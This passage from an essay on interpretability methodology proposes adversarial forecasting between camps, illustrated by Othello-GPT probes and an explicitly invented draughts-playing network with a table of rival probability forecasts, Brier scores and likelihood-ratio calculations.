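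The remedy is to ask for $a$ in advance. Integrated information theory predicted synchrony involving early visual areas, but the recordings from inside the skull included only 12 electrodes there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers acknowledged that this might explain why they didn't find synchrony. If the theory's supporters had stated beforehand how likely such sparse recordings were to detect real synchrony, readers would know how much weight to give that explanation.

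According to Negro, who follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, theorists may rationally keep a theory's core and revise an auxiliary assumption, provided that the revised theory makes new predictions and some of them come true. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, which will be an opportunity to check such predictions.

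Interpretability predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions. A claim that a network represents a board implies a prediction about a probe only if one also assumes that the representation is linear, that it is in the layer being probed, and that the labels match how the network divides up the board. Linear probes for black and white discs failed in Othello-GPT because the labels were wrong, even though the network did represent the board.

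### Five questions about an invented network

The following example and its numbers are invented. Researchers have trained a network on 20 million random legal games of draughts (checkers) but have not yet examined it. The games use 8×8 boards placed at various positions within a 10×10 grid of coordinates, and every game record begins with the board's corners. The training data therefore includes every coordinate but no full 10×10 board.

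Supporters expect the network to have a world model, and sceptics expect local rules that work well on familiar boards. The questions don't include the phrases "world model" or "local rules". The baseline for the first question is the score of a predictor that follows each piece from square to square but never removes captured pieces.

| Question | Sceptics | Supporters | Neutral reader after "yes" | Neutral reader after "no" |
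|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a linear probe on a layer chosen beforehand recover at least 80% of the headroom above the floor? | 0.60 | 0.95 | 61% | 11% |
| 2. Do edits that delete a piece from the probe's board make that piece's moves at least 90% less probable, in at least 80% of positions, while random edits do so in under 10%? | 0.30 | 0.85 | 74% | 18% |
| 3. If two move orders lead to the same position, do the probabilities of all next moves agree to within 2 percentage points, in at least 95% of cases? | 0.35 | 0.80 | 70% | 24% |
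| 4. On a full 10×10 board, is the network's top choice legal in at least 95% of positions? | 0.05 | 0.40 | 89% | 39% |
| 5. Does a program that tries to provoke illegal replies on an 8×8 board succeed in fewer than 10% of games? | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% | 46% |

The last two columns show how confident a reader who started at 50% should be in the supporters' view after learning the answer to that question alone. A successful probe raises that confidence only to 61%, because the sceptics also thought success more likely than not. A failed probe would lower it by much more. For the larger board, a success would raise it a lot, while a failure would lower it only a little.

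Suppose the answers turn out to be yes, yes, yes, no and no. The supporters' average Brier score is 0.053 and the sceptics' is 0.216, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 0.5. Multiplying the five likelihood ratios gives

$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \times \frac{0.85}{0.30} \times \frac{0.80}{0.35} \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 5.5,$$

which would take the neutral reader from 50% to 84.5%.

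That figure is too high, because the answers aren't independent. The edits in question 2 use the directions that the probe found, so they can hardly succeed if the probe fails. If they can't succeed at all in that case, the probability of "yes" to both questions equals the probability of "yes" to the second, which was 0.30 for the sceptics and 0.85 for the supporters. The first ratio drops out, the total falls to about 3.4, and the reader should end up at 77.5%. Other links between the questions could also change the total. The organizers should therefore ask for conditional probabilities, such as how likely the edits are to work if the probe does.

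If the answer about the larger board had been "yes" and the other answers had stayed the same, the reader would have reached about 98%. The dispute began with Othello-GPT, where probes and edits had already worked, so the question about the larger board offers the most new information.

These percentages compare only the two camps. Someone who had agreed with the supporters on the first three questions and with the sceptics on the last two would have beaten the supporters by about 1.9 to 1. Negro makes a similar point about the consciousness experiment, whose first test couldn't single out either theory because several rival theories made the same predictions.

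### Few forecasters, no spokesmen and the wrong questions

Interpretability has few forecasters, and only seven people answered the maze questionnaire. Language models might eventually provide some of the missing forecasts. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 past comparisons between methods, and it chose correctly for 64.4% of pairs, compared with 48.9% for the experts on the same pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% accuracy on a similar task for a much smaller fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, that model was right only 20.13% of the time, far below chance for a choice between two options, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form. A model like this could provide a neutral forecast for comparison, but its forecast wouldn't commit either side to a prediction.

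Organizers will also struggle to find people who can make predictions for a whole side. Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, and Dehaene could negotiate for their theories. Hubinger or Turner might do the same for theirs, but nobody speaks for everyone who thinks that language models only learn surface statistics. Bender could reasonably decline, since the argument she made with Koller was about meaning rather than probes. Organizers can ask individuals to answer under their own names. If those forecasts fail, other sceptics can still say they would have answered differently, though they will be less convincing if they passed up the chance to answer.

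People who fear embarrassment can put every probability near 0.5. They will score about 0.25 on each question whatever happens, and can't claim afterwards that their theory predicted the result.

The consciousness project was slow and expensive. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such collaborations take years and compare only a few theories at a time, although the field has more than two dozen. Training and examining a small network costs far less than studying 256 brains, so in interpretability most of the work would be agreeing on the questions.

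Those questions can still miss the result that matters. A questionnaire about Othello-GPT in 2022 would probably have left out the distinction between "mine" and "theirs". Researchers can avoid this by writing the questions after they have the results but before they publish. TurnTrout did this with the maze network. He asked, among other things, whether a positive activation might mark where the mouse is trying to go, so that changing it would redirect the mouse. This is close to what the team reported about channel 55. But such a specific question can give the answer away, so the organizers also need to ask about things that didn't happen, as in Betley's survey. Forecasters also have to trust the organizers not to choose only questions that will embarrass the other side.
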